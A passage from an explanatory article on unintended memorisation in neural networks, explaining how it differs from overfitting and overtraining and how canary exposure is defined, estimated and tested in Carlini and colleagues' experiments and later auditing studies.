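# Unintended memorisation in neural networks: how it differs from overfitting and overtraining, and how it is measured

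## Overfitting, overtraining and unintended memorisation: three different things

Unintended memorisation occurs when a neural network stores specific pieces of its training data that are irrelevant to the task it has to learn. A network that completes sentences in emails has to learn grammar, spelling and common phrases. If it also stores an identity number that one person typed in one message, it may suggest that number to someone else who types the right opening words. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) named the phenomenon and argued from experiments that it differs from overfitting and overtraining, two older and better-known problems.

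A model overfits when it does better, on average, on its training data than on new data from the same source. It overtrains when training continues past the point at which it does best on new data. Overtraining is easy to prevent by stopping sooner. If memorisation were only a symptom of overtraining, stopping sooner would prevent it too, and developers could rely mostly on the usual measurements. Much of the research on memorisation since 2018 bears on whether this is true.

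### Training a language model

Most experiments on unintended memorisation use language models. A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a good model of English gives "lamb" a high probability after "Mary had a little" and "the" a low one, although "the" is much more common overall. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

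The same probabilities, multiplied together, give the probability of a whole sequence. The product is usually tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, reverse the sign and call the result the sequence's log-perplexity:

log-perplexity(x₁ … xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Log-perplexity is measured in bits. If a model gives the three tokens of a short sequence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the tokens contribute 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the log-perplexity is 6 bits and the sequence has a probability of 1 in 64. A low value means that the sequence is likely under the model, but it does not show that the sequence was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English will give "Mary had a little lamb" a lower log-perplexity than "correct horse battery staple", even if it trained on the second phrase and never on the first. A test for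 memorisation therefore has to compare a sequence with similar ones that the model did not train on. Exposure, the measure they devised, is based on this comparison.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For a language model the loss is in essence the log-perplexity per token, averaged over the text. The usual method is gradient descent. The training program draws a small batch of examples, often between 32 and 1,024, computes the loss on them and works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Then it moves all the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

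θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (average gradient of the loss over the batch)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Training on a small dataset commonly takes many epochs, so the network processes the same sentence many times. The rule applies equally to a token that follows from the grammar of its sentence and a digit of somebody's identity number. A low probability on either token adds to the loss, and the step tends to raise both probabilities.

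Because a network can do well on its training data without having learnt anything useful elsewhere, developers divide their data into three sets. They train the network by gradient descent on the training set, use the validation set only to measure the loss repeatedly during training, and keep the test set for a single measurement at the end. Training loss normally keeps falling, while validation loss falls to a lowest point, the validation minimum, and may then rise. Early stopping means ending training at that minimum, or keeping the copy of the network saved there. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, finding the right moment can take some experimenting, and a popular method is to evaluate the network on the validation set after each epoch.

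### Overfitting and overtraining

Overfitting is a gap between two averages. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define it through the average generalisation error:

generalisation error = expected loss on a new example − expected loss on a training example

The new example comes from the same distribution as the training data, and the averages are over all the training sets that one might have drawn. The larger the difference, the more the model overfits. Overtraining means training for too long. Carlini and colleagues illustrate it with a large language model trained on a small dataset. Its training loss fell steadily, but its validation loss fell only until epoch 16 and then rose.

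Overfitting and overtraining often occur together, but a model can overfit without being overtrained. Training loss has usually fallen below validation loss by the time validation loss reaches its minimum, so early stopping at that point does not remove the gap. Finding memorisation at or before that minimum therefore rules out overtraining as the cause, but does not by itself rule out overfitting.

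For "overtraining", Carlini and colleagues cite *Neural network studies. 1. Comparison of overfitting and overtraining* (Tetko, Livingstone and Luik, 1995), a paper from a chemistry journal. According to *Regularization methods vs large training sets* (Vega, Carrillo Calvet and Jiménez Andrade, 2019), that paper defined overfitting as exceeding the best network size, and overtraining as exceeding the number of epochs the network needs, after which its predictive ability starts to decay. That definition of overtraining is still current, but overfitting is now defined by a measured gap between training and test performance, not by a cause such as too large a network. *Data modelling with neural networks* (Livingstone, Manallack and Tetko, 1997) also listed overfitting and overtraining as separate problems.

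Others did not clearly separate overfitting from overtraining. The website of the Virtual Computational Chemistry Laboratory, which cites the 1995 paper, describes a validation error that rises while the training error falls as "overtraining/overfitting", and *Learning to Play* treats overfitting as a consequence of overtraining. There was less confusion about the remedy. *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, also from 1995, describes the rule that developers still follow, which is to split the examples into two sets, train on one, and stop where the error on the other is lowest.

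Carlini and colleagues use these terms inconsistently across publications. In their paper, they write "overtraining" instead of "overfitting" to make explicit that they mean the point at which validation loss stops decreasing. In the accompanying blog post, *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, Carlini (2019) uses "overfitting" throughout, in two senses. He first explains it as higher accuracy on training data than on test data. Later, under a heading to the effect that memorisation is not overfitting, he describes a model whose test loss has begun to rise, which is overtraining. Someone who reads only the post could easily think that this experiment tests the gap between training and test accuracy.

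Language-model developers have since given "overtrained" another meaning. For a fixed amount of computation, there is a best balance between model size and the number of training tokens. A model trained on more tokens than this compute-optimal number is overtrained in the new sense. Developers do this on purpose because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one, and the validation loss may still be falling when they stop. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which very long training makes a model adapt less well when its developers later train it further on a narrower task. Neither the new definition nor this effect involves a validation minimum. When Carlini and colleagues write that none of their results are due to overtraining, they mean the older sense.

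### A property of one example

Carlini and colleagues use the term unintended memorisation for cases where a trained network may reveal the presence of out-of-distribution training data, meaning data that is irrelevant to the learning task and does not help the model's accuracy. A clear example is a random number in a collection of news articles. Knowledge of English or finance does not make one nine-digit number more likely than another, so if a model strongly favours the number that occurred in its training data, memorisation is the only plausible explanation. Carlini and colleagues grant that it may even be desirable for a model to memorise phrases that do follow the patterns of the language. Their definition is therefore narrow and leaves out, for example, a paragraph of a novel that a model can reproduce word for word but that is also ordinary good English. This narrowness allows a clean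 test, because an experimenter can plant a random sequence, known as a canary, and be sure that learning the language well would not have helped the model to predict it.

In the blog post, Carlini distinguishes unintended memorisation from overfitting by scope. Overfitting is a global phenomenon that concerns the complete dataset, while unintended memorisation is local and can be defined only for an individual example, such as one credit card number or password. Informally, a model has memorised such a value if it assigns that value a significantly higher likelihood than expected by chance.

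A small calculation shows how far apart the global and the local can lie. Take a training corpus of a million tokens that contains one secret, 20 tokens long. Suppose that the model at first gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of about 1 in 1,000, a cost of 10 bits per token, and that after memorising the secret it gives each of them a probability of 1, a cost of 0. The log-perplexity of the secret has dropped from 200 bits to nothing, so that a sequence the model would practically never have produced has become a certainty. Meanwhile the average training loss has fallen by

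20 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0002 bits per token.

Validation loss need not have changed, since the secret does not occur in the validation set. A change of 0.0002 is too small to see on a loss curve. In one of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues treated a rise in validation loss at least fifty times as large, from 1.18 to 1.19, as insignificant.

Conversely, a model can overfit substantially without memorising much of any one passage. Suppose it overfits by 0.1 bits per token, five hundred times as much as in the previous example, but evenly across the corpus. Each 20-token passage then gains 2 bits, which makes it four times as likely as it would otherwise have been. A random string that started at 200 bits would still be at 198, and no attacker would recover it. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, and one that overfits heavily has probably memorised many individual examples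 too. But the size of the gap between training and test loss doesn't show how the gain is spread, and a model can store a secret in full even when the gap is too small to see.

### What earlier work had established

Researchers already knew before 2018 that networks can memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took standard image classifiers and replaced the label of every training picture with a random one. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by storing them. On CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on its training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training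 set and scored 85.75% on the test set. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

The result held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, Zhang and colleagues reached 95.20% training accuracy without retuning any settings, and still reached about 90% with explicit regularisers, the standard measures against overfitting, switched on. There were exceptions, such as AlexNet, another image classifier, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10 once they added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Theorists concluded that a network's architecture does not by itself explain why it generalises, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still interprets the experiment this way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) addresses the related puzzle of why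 a perfect fit to real training data so often does no harm on new data. Double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, raises similar questions.

The random-label experiment is suggestive about unintended memorisation but not conclusive. When all the labels are random, there is nothing else to learn, so memorising them is the task. The runs with partly random labels come closer to unintended memorisation, because the networks learned the remaining signal and also fitted the wrong labels. But Zhang and colleagues trained these networks until the training error was zero, and the error on new pictures grew steadily with the share of wrong labels. A network with a real task might still learn the pattern first and store stray facts only late, when validation loss is already getting worse.

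Privacy researchers had approached the matter from the attacker's side, through membership inference. The attacker has access to a model and to one example, and must decide whether the example was in the training data. A correct answer can do harm without revealing any text: if the model trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, membership gives away the diagnosis. Yeom and colleagues turned this into a game. An experimenter trains a model, tosses a coin and, depending on the result, hands the attacker either a random training example or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker says which it is, and scores an advantage of

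2 × (probability of a correct answer) − 1,

so that pure guessing earns 0 and near-certainty close to 1. Yeom and colleagues proved, for several simple attacks, that the advantage depends on the generalisation error, in some cases in direct proportion. The reason is not hard to see. If losses on training examples are lower on average, an attacker who answers "member" whenever the loss is low will be right more often than chance allows. Overfitting is in this sense sufficient for membership inference.

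Yeom and colleagues also proved that a model can leak membership without overfitting. This result is further from the claim of Carlini and colleagues than it sounds, because the proof relies on a training algorithm that an adversary has subverted. The resulting model generalises almost as well as a normally trained one, but its answers to queries reveal exactly which examples it trained on. Yeom and colleagues built such networks and recovered membership however well the networks generalised. A small generalisation gap therefore does not guarantee privacy. The construction does not show whether ordinary gradient descent, without an adversary, also produces models that leak without overfitting.

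Their measure is poorly suited to finding a single secret because the attacker's advantage is an average over the training set. If a model reveals one record in a million with certainty and nothing about the others, the advantage is about one in a million, which is as hard to notice as a change of 0.0002 bits in the loss. To detect such a case, a tester has to know which record to examine, and the simplest way to know is to insert that record into the training set.

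## The random number in the Penn Treebank: how exposure is measured

For their first demonstration, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to the Penn Treebank, a 5 MB dataset of financial news. They then trained a language model on this text to predict one character at a time. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in order and carries information about earlier characters forward in its internal state. It had two layers of 200 units each and about 600,000 parameters. They stopped training when validation loss reached its minimum, so the model was not overtrained.

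They then gave the model the beginning of the planted sentence, "My social security number is 078-". Choosing the most likely character at each step produced the rest of the number. When they repeated the experiment with the first two to four digits, the model always completed the remaining five to seven. Six missing digits can be filled in a million ways, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

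Carlini and colleagues add that the model was much smaller than the 5 MB of text and so could not have learnt the corpus by rote. The size difference does not prove this, because the corpus compresses to 1.7 MB, which is less than the 2.4 MB the parameters take up. But when they later rounded every parameter to 8 bits, cutting the model to a quarter of its size, a planted number was still the most likely candidate.

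A completion test gives only a yes or a no. In Carlini and colleagues' slides for a conference talk, the planted sentence is "Nicholas's Social Security Number is 281-26-5017", and one completion that comes before the full number is "2812hroke a year". The first four digits are right and the rest is nonsense. The model has stored something about the number, but a completion test would count this as a failure.

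Log-perplexity is a graded measure, but it depends heavily on the model, the application and the dataset. It also mixes memorisation with ordinary knowledge of the language, as the example of "Mary had a little lamb" showed. For a fairer comparison, the slides pair "correct horse battery staple" with "agony library older dolphin". Both are four unrelated words, and neither is better English than the other. If a model gives the first phrase a probability of 0.3 and the second almost zero, only training on the first can account for the difference.

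### From rank to exposure

Exposure extends this comparison from one alternative to all of them. A canary has a fixed part, called the format, and a random part. In the main example, the format is "The random number is" and the random part is nine digits, which allows 10⁹ different sentences. Carlini and colleagues drew the number 281265017 at random, planted the resulting sentence in the Penn Treebank and trained a new model of the same design. They then computed the log-perplexity of all billion candidates and sorted them from most to least likely. The planted canary's position in this list is its rank, which in this case was first.

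To turn a rank into a measure, they considered how much the model would help someone to guess the number. Without the model, a guesser can only try candidates in random order and will need half of them on average, here 500 million. With the model, the guesser can start from the most likely candidate and work down the list, and will reach the canary after as many guesses as its rank. There may be better strategies, but this one is clearly effective. If |R| is the number of candidates, the model reduces the work by a factor of

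(|R| ÷ 2) ÷ rank.

Only the rough scale of this factor matters, so they took its logarithm:

log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1.

Finally, they dropped the constant 1 to simplify later calculations, which leaves the definition:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

For a billion candidates, log₂|R| is 29.9. The planted number, at rank 1, therefore has an exposure of 29.9, the highest possible. At rank 1,000 the exposure would be 19.9, and each halving of the rank would add 1. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, and the least likely candidate has 0.

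Because of the dropped constant, a model that is no help in guessing the canary typically gives an exposure of 1. A canary scores 0 only if every other candidate is more likely, so *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, mistakenly equates an exposure of 0 with no memorisation. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) shows that canaries ranked purely by chance have a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, and that a quarter of them score 2 or more. Chance alone produces an exposure of k or higher with a probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ. An exposure of 10 is therefore strong evidence of memorisation if only one canary was tested, but a tester who uses a thousand canaries should expect about one such value even if the model has memorised nothing.

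Jagielski also connects exposure to membership inference. Take the canary with the median loss, and let an attacker declare every sequence with a lower loss to be training data. The attacker catches half of the canaries. If the median exposure is m, the attacker also wrongly accuses a share of about 1 in 2ᵐ of the sequences that were never planted. The rate of correct accusations is therefore 2ᵐ⁻¹ times the rate of false ones. Differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one example can affect the trained model, caps this ratio at e to the power of ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. It follows that

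ε ≥ ln 2 × (m − 1).

A median exposure of 11 would thus rule out any ε below 6.9. If the tester planted each canary ten times, the bound must be divided by ten, giving 0.69. A proper audit must also allow for sampling error.

### What a rank leaves out

Exposure records the planted number's rank in the sorted list, but not the size of its lead. The planted number, 281265017, had a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits. The runner-up, 281265117, differs from it in one digit and had 18.56 bits, and the next few were also close variants. The difference of 3.93 bits makes the planted number about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, but its exposure would have been 29.9 whether it had led by 0.01 bits or by 20.

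An exposure of 3 means that one candidate in eight is at least as likely as the canary. It doesn't measure how much more likely the canary is than the others. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless sometimes describe exposure as a ratio of probabilities. They say a canary with an exposure of 3 is 8 times more likely than another random sequence, and one with an exposure of 10 is 1,000 times more likely. Their slides also present exposure as the canary's probability compared with the expected probability of other candidates. If exposure were such a ratio, the number at the top of the list would be a billion times as likely as another candidate, but it was only 15 times as likely as the next one.

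A high exposure does not mean that the model will readily produce the canary either. In the same experiment, the most likely character after "The random number is" was a 0, but the planted number starts with a 2, so always choosing the most likely character would not have produced it. Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022) measure the probability of generating a secret directly in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*. If that probability is 1 in 2ᵇ, the secret has b bits of secrecy, and an attacker who samples from the model needs about 2ᵇ attempts to obtain it. At 14.63 bits, that is roughly 25,000 attempts. An attacker who knows the format and can score every candidate would rank the same number first. Exposure is meant for this better-informed attacker, and separate experiments were needed to test how well it predicts the actual recovery of text.

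The ceiling also rises with the number of candidates. It is 29.9 for nine digits, 13.3 for four, and 144 for eight words drawn from a vocabulary of 267,735. An exposure of 30 can therefore be the maximum in one test and modest in another. Carlini and colleagues defend this by arguing that revealing one secret out of a vast number of possibilities does more damage than revealing one out of a few dozen. A test with few candidates, however, cannot distinguish strong memorisation from luck. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small language models for computer-security teams, uses 20 canaries such as IP addresses, each planted ten times and ranked against 100 similar variants. The ceiling is then log₂ 101, or 6.7. A canary that the model never stored has a 1 in 101 chance of reaching it, and the chance that at least one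 of 20 such canaries does is about 18%.

### Estimating exposure without scoring every candidate

Scoring a billion sentences is expensive, and scoring every sequence of eight words is impossible. Carlini and colleagues therefore give two approximations. Both start from the observation that rank divided by |R| is simply the share of candidates that are at least as likely as the canary, so that

exposure = −log₂(share of candidates at least as likely as the canary).

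The simpler method estimates this share from a random sample. If 40 of 10,000 sampled candidates are at least as likely as the canary, the estimated share is 0.004 and the exposure is about 8. This works well for canaries that the model has memorised weakly or not at all. If the model has memorised a canary strongly, the sample will usually contain no candidate as likely. With a billion candidates, a sample of 10,000 will more often than not miss all of the 50,000 most likely. The tester then learns that the exposure is probably above about 13, but not whether it is 15 or 29.9.

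The other method fits a curve to the sampled log-perplexities and extrapolates. Carlini and colleagues used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. If ρ is the fitted curve and L the log-perplexity of the canary, the share of more likely candidates is the area under the curve to the left of L:

exposure ≈ −log₂ ∫₀ᴸ ρ(x) dx.

They compared the curve with the log-perplexities of all one billion candidates and found an almost perfect match. A statistical test on a million samples did not reject the curve, though they note that such a test can never confirm that two distributions are the same. A million samples also include very few from the far left end of the curve, where the estimate for a well-memorised canary comes from.

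The fitted estimate can exceed the true maximum. In the real list no candidate can rank higher than first, so the share cannot fall below one in a billion, but the area under the curve to the left of L keeps shrinking as L gets smaller. When Carlini and colleagues compared network designs on the Penn Treebank, the estimates for recurrent networks ran from 35 to 38, although the format allows at most 29.9. An estimate of 38 means that the curve predicts only one candidate in about 275 billion would do as well as the canary, and there are only a billion candidates. Such values are useful because they recover some of the information that the rank discards, separating a canary that is far ahead of the other candidates from one that is barely first. But exact and fitted exposures are not interchangeable, and readers who compare figures from different papers need to know which kind they are looking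 at.

### The test and its design choices

Carlini and colleagues turned the experiment into a test with four steps. The developer

1. chooses a format and draws random canaries from it,
2. inserts them into the training data, some of them once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times,
3. trains a model exactly as the final model will be trained, with the same optimiser, settings and number of steps, and
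4. computes the exposure of each canary and plots it against the number of insertions.

The plot is useful because a single value shows little about how rare a secret must be to remain safe. When a made-up social security number was inserted once into the training data of an English-to-Vietnamese translation network, trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, its exposure was about 10. After four insertions, the network had memorised it completely.

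Carlini and colleagues say the exact format makes little difference in practice, but results in their appendix partly contradict this. They measured canaries after 10 epochs, before the models had fully memorised them, and averaged over ten models. Exposure was 6.1 when the tester knew only the digits, 7.1 when the tester also knew the five characters before the number, and 7.5 with five characters on either side. The canary and the models were the same each time, so the increase came only from how well the tester could detect what the models had stored. In separately trained models, a canary with dashes between its digits reached 11.1, a 32-fold improvement in rank over 6.1.

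Carlini and colleagues considered the kind of randomness the most important choice. They recommend canaries far out of distribution for estimating the worst case, and canaries closer to the real data for estimating something nearer the average. Later work complicates this advice. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They planted 3,000 canaries of each kind, held back another 3,000 for comparison, and measured how well an attacker could tell the planted canaries from the held-back ones.

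Mitchell and colleagues found that strings of random tokens, the most outlandish canaries, gave weaker signals at fewer than 30 repetitions than text that a language model had written at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. At the highest temperature they tried, the text looks like random tokens to a human reader, but each token still depends somewhat on the ones before it. When the attacker had to complete the last 10 tokens of a 60-token canary, text from moderate temperatures worked best. They also found that the more parameters are being trained, the more random the text that the model memorises most strongly. A small add-on may lack the capacity to store pure noise, in which case a random canary would understate the risk to real but unusual messages.

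Which canaries work best also depends on what the attacker can see. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) considers companies that keep a model private and release only text it has written. Canaries designed for testing the model directly do poorly here, because a string completely unlike ordinary data hardly influences what the model writes. A canary that begins like ordinary data and ends in something improbable did better than one that was ordinary or improbable throughout.

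### Canaries in supervised fine-tuning

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) is the most detailed study of these choices so far. It examines supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on pairs of inputs and desired answers. The loss counts only the answer, but the model can use the input to predict it. In the simplest task, the input is a rough email and the answer is a polished version. Each canary is an email with an invented sender and a four-digit code. The code always appears in the answer, but its form in the input varies: it is written in plain digits, encoded, or replaced with the word "redacted". After training, the researchers hide the code from the input and rank it against all 10,000 possibilities, so exposure can be at most 13.3.

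When the code was redacted during training, the models had to link it to the sender and the email, and quickly did, but they memorised almost nothing when it was visible. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to sort bank customers' queries, which raised its accuracy on the task from 56% to over 91%. The median exposure reached the ceiling after 16 appearances of each redacted canary, but stayed below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 appearances of each visible one. In a model that reads screenshots, the median reached the ceiling after four appearances with the code masked, but was only 1.39 after 128 with the code visible.

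The models trained on visible codes had learnt to copy. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code into the input, the bank model reproduced the new code every time and the screenshot model did so in 91.2% of cases. The loss probably explains this. When a digit is visible in the input, the model already gives it a probability close to 1, so the digit adds almost nothing to the loss and training does little to store it. Results with encoded codes support this explanation. When the input gave the code in binary, or as a list of fruits that stood for digits, exposure generally lay between the two extremes, though which encoding led to more memorisation depended on the model.

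The random number in the Penn Treebank resembles the redacted case, since nothing earlier in the sentence reveals it. An auditor who planted canaries with codes visible in the input would get reassuringly low exposure values, but these would not apply to secrets that the model has to produce from memory. An auditor who only checked whether the model produced the right code with the input intact could mistake copying for memorisation.

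If canaries with different numbers of insertions are planted in the same dataset, as advised, the resulting plot of exposure against insertions may make rare secrets look more exposed than they would be on their own. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries appearing four times in the bank model's training data had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries appeared four times, but 13.3, the ceiling, when others in the same run appeared more often. The mixed runs also contained a different total number of canary examples, which could have contributed. But in an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, they kept all the examples the same and only moved a second group of canaries from after the first group to before it. This raised the exposure of 86% of the canaries in the first group.

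A canary's position in the training data also affected its exposure, and the direction of the effect depended on the learning rate. With eight appearances and a constant learning rate, the median exposure in the bank model was 3.7 for canaries in the first fifth of training and 13.3 for those in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell gradually towards the end, as is common in practice, the early canaries had a median of 8.8 and the late ones 1.3, barely above chance.

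## Testing whether memorisation is overtraining: the 2019 experiments

If overtraining caused memorisation, a canary's exposure would stay near chance while the loss on held-out text was falling, and would climb only after that loss began to rise. Carlini and colleagues tested this with two training runs on parts of the Penn Treebank. In one, they measured exposure after every gradient step of the first few epochs. In the other, they kept training long after the held-out loss had reached its lowest point.

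### The first three epochs

To follow the early stages, they trained on 10% of the corpus. They put the canary near the beginning and turned off shuffling, which normally reorders the data at random before each epoch, so that the canary appeared at the same point in every pass. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch containing the canary. Carlini writes in the blog post that exposure then decayed only slightly before the canary appeared again.

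After one epoch the exposure was 3, and after three epochs it was 8. Nobody could have extracted the number from the model at that stage, because at an exposure of 8 about four million of the billion candidates still rank ahead of the correct one. But the model had begun to store the number while it was still far from overtrained. Even in the other run, which used half as much text, test loss kept falling until epoch 10.

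An exposure of 3 in a single model could well be chance, but Carlini and colleagues also report stronger evidence from the same stage of training. They trained 100 models for one epoch each on the full corpus, with one random number inserted once, and compared its likelihood with that of another random number they had left out. The inserted number was more likely in 88 of the models. If the models had stored nothing, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The 88% figure also agrees well with an exposure of 3, at which a canary is more likely than seven out of eight random alternatives, or 87.5%. One appearance in the training data was therefore enough to have a measurable effect.

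### Past the validation minimum

For the overtraining run, Carlini and colleagues cut the corpus to 5%, about 250 kilobytes, and raised the learning rate slightly. Test loss, used here as validation loss, dropped quickly to its minimum at epoch 10 and then rose, while training loss continued to fall. Exposure rose during the same ten epochs. At epoch 5, when test loss was still far from its minimum, an attacker who knew the first half of the number could already have used the model to identify the second half. Estimated exposure was highest at epoch 10 and lower at epoch 40, after 30 epochs of overtraining, a statistically significant difference (p < .001).

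The 2019 experiments contradict the idea that memorisation is a product of overtraining. The canary's estimated exposure rose while the model was still getting better at predicting new text, and it was highest when validation loss reached its minimum, so a developer who stopped training there would have kept the version of the network with the highest estimated exposure.

The two curves give much weaker support to the stronger claim that exposure grows only while the model is learning, because exact exposure has a ceiling. The canary ranked first among the billion candidates at every epoch after 10, so its exact exposure stayed at 29.9 and could not have risen even if the model had stored the number more firmly. The fall that Carlini and colleagues report appears only in the fitted estimate, which has no ceiling, and they say the decline has little practical effect.

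A fitted estimate can fall without any loss of the stored number, because it depends on the canary's distance from the bulk of the candidates relative to their spread. Suppose the candidates' log-perplexities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 bits, and the canary lies 28 bits below their average. The canary is then 7 standard deviations out, and its estimated exposure is 39.5. If further training widens the spread to 4.5 bits and changes nothing else, the canary is only 6.2 standard deviations out and the estimate drops to 31.9, although the canary is as likely as before and still ranks first. The ranks don't show whether the spread widened in this way between epochs 10 and 40 or the canary itself became less likely. The model did not forget the canary, though its margin over the other candidates shrank by the fitted measure.

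The run thus shows that the model had memorised the number by about the time test loss reached its minimum, and that it retained the number through the overtraining that followed. Because the measure had a ceiling, the run cannot show whether memorisation would have continued to strengthen. In some later experiments on fine-tuned language models, measured memorisation kept rising.

### How far one canary can be trusted

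The evidence from both runs comes from one small model and one format. The reduced corpus also made the canary more prominent. Its 30 characters make up about one in 170,000 characters of the full corpus but one in 8,000 of the 5% sample, and with the sample the model took far fewer training steps on other text between appearances of the canary.

Other experiments by Carlini and colleagues indicate how robust the result is. When they repeatedly trained the model on the full corpus with one canary planted once, the canary ranked first in 80% of the runs and in the top ten in the rest. When they planted several different canaries, each with its own opening words and each appearing once, the share that an attacker could single out fell to 11% with ten canaries, 2% with fifty and 0.1% with five hundred. These percentages amount to about one canary per model or less, so the model did not store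 every rare string in its training data. But when each of the five hundred canaries appeared five times, an attacker could single out 98% of them.

The researchers also trained an unmodified word-level model with 48 million parameters, 80 times as many as the character-level one, until its validation loss reached its minimum. A nine-digit canary had an estimated exposure of 25 when written as separate digits, but only 12 when spelt out in words ("one two three four"). Both values are far above chance, so memorisation without overtraining was not limited to the small network. But the larger model memorised the canary less strongly than the small one did, despite having ample room to store the whole corpus, so spare capacity alone does not explain the effect.

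### Different networks with the same number of parameters

Carlini and colleagues next compared nine networks with about 620,000 parameters each. Four were recurrent networks, either LSTMs or the somewhat simpler GRUs. The other five were convolutional networks (CNNs), which predict each character from a fixed window of earlier ones. Two of the CNNs used WaveNet, which spaces out its connections to cover a longer window.

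| Network | Estimated exposure | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 38 | 1.17 |
| GRU, two layers | 37 | 1.18 |
| GRU, one layer | 36 | 1.18 |
| LSTM, two layers | 35 | 1.16 |
| CNN, one layer | 24 | 1.29 |
| CNN, four layers | 22 | 1.25 |
| WaveNet, four layers | 20 | 1.25 |
| CNN, two layers | 19 | 1.28 |
| WaveNet, two layers | 18 | 1.24 |

The recurrent networks predicted new text better than the convolutional ones and also memorised more, the opposite of what one would expect if memorisation were a symptom of poor generalisation. This pattern does not hold within each family, though. The two-layer LSTM had the lowest test loss of all and the lowest exposure among the recurrent networks, while the one-layer CNN had the highest test loss of all and the highest exposure among the convolutional ones. All four recurrent values are above the ceiling, so they differ only in the estimated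 margin above it. The convolutional values are below the ceiling and correspond to between 60 and 3,800 candidates ranked ahead of the canary.

### Equal loss, unequal exposure

The batch-size experiment is more informative about overfitting. Carlini and colleagues trained ten LSTMs for each combination of five widths and seven batch sizes, and averaged the estimated exposures.

| Width of network | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 1,024 |
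|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| 100 units | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| 150 units | 6.9 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| 200 units | 9.0 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| 250 units | 6.4 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 35.4 | 31.2 | 26.0 | 24.4 |

They conclude that larger batches lead to more memorisation. That holds throughout for the two narrowest networks, but not for the others. Exposure peaks at a batch size of 512 with 150 units, and at 128 with 200 or 250 units. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 lowered the widest network's exposure by 11, to below its level at 256.

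The losses hardly changed across the batch sizes. Carlini and colleagues report a final training loss of about 1.11 and a test loss of about 1.17. The gap between them, the usual measure of overfitting, was therefore about 0.06 both for the 200-unit models with an exposure of 9.0 and for those with 32.5. An exposure of 9.0 leaves around two million candidates ranked ahead of the canary, while 32.5 puts the canary at the top of the list. A developer who looked only at the two losses could not have told these models apart. The experiment shows that the size of the gap is a poor guide to how strongly a model has memorised one rare sequence, though it does not show memorisation in a model with no gap at all.

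The same results suggest that exposure does not simply follow learning, because the models had learnt the language equally well but differed greatly in how much they had memorised. One possible reason is the decay seen in the step-by-step run. With batches of 16, the network takes 64 times as many steps between two appearances of the canary as with batches of 1,024, and each step on other text may erase a little of what it memorised. This would not explain why exposure falls again for the wider networks.

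For other training choices, exposure did rise with accuracy. Carlini and colleagues tried six optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes, and two ways of drawing batches. The resulting models differed in accuracy. When they compared all the models at the same accuracy, using earlier copies of the more accurate ones, they found no significant difference in exposure.

### The usual remedies

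If overtraining does not cause memorisation, methods designed to prevent overtraining should not be expected to cure it. Early stopping had already failed, since the canary was recoverable at the validation minimum. Carlini and colleagues tested three more methods:

- Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, favours simpler solutions.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot come to depend on a few of them. They trained ten models at each dropout rate, to average out the differences between runs.
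- Quantisation, the rounding of every parameter to 8 bits, leaves less room for detail.

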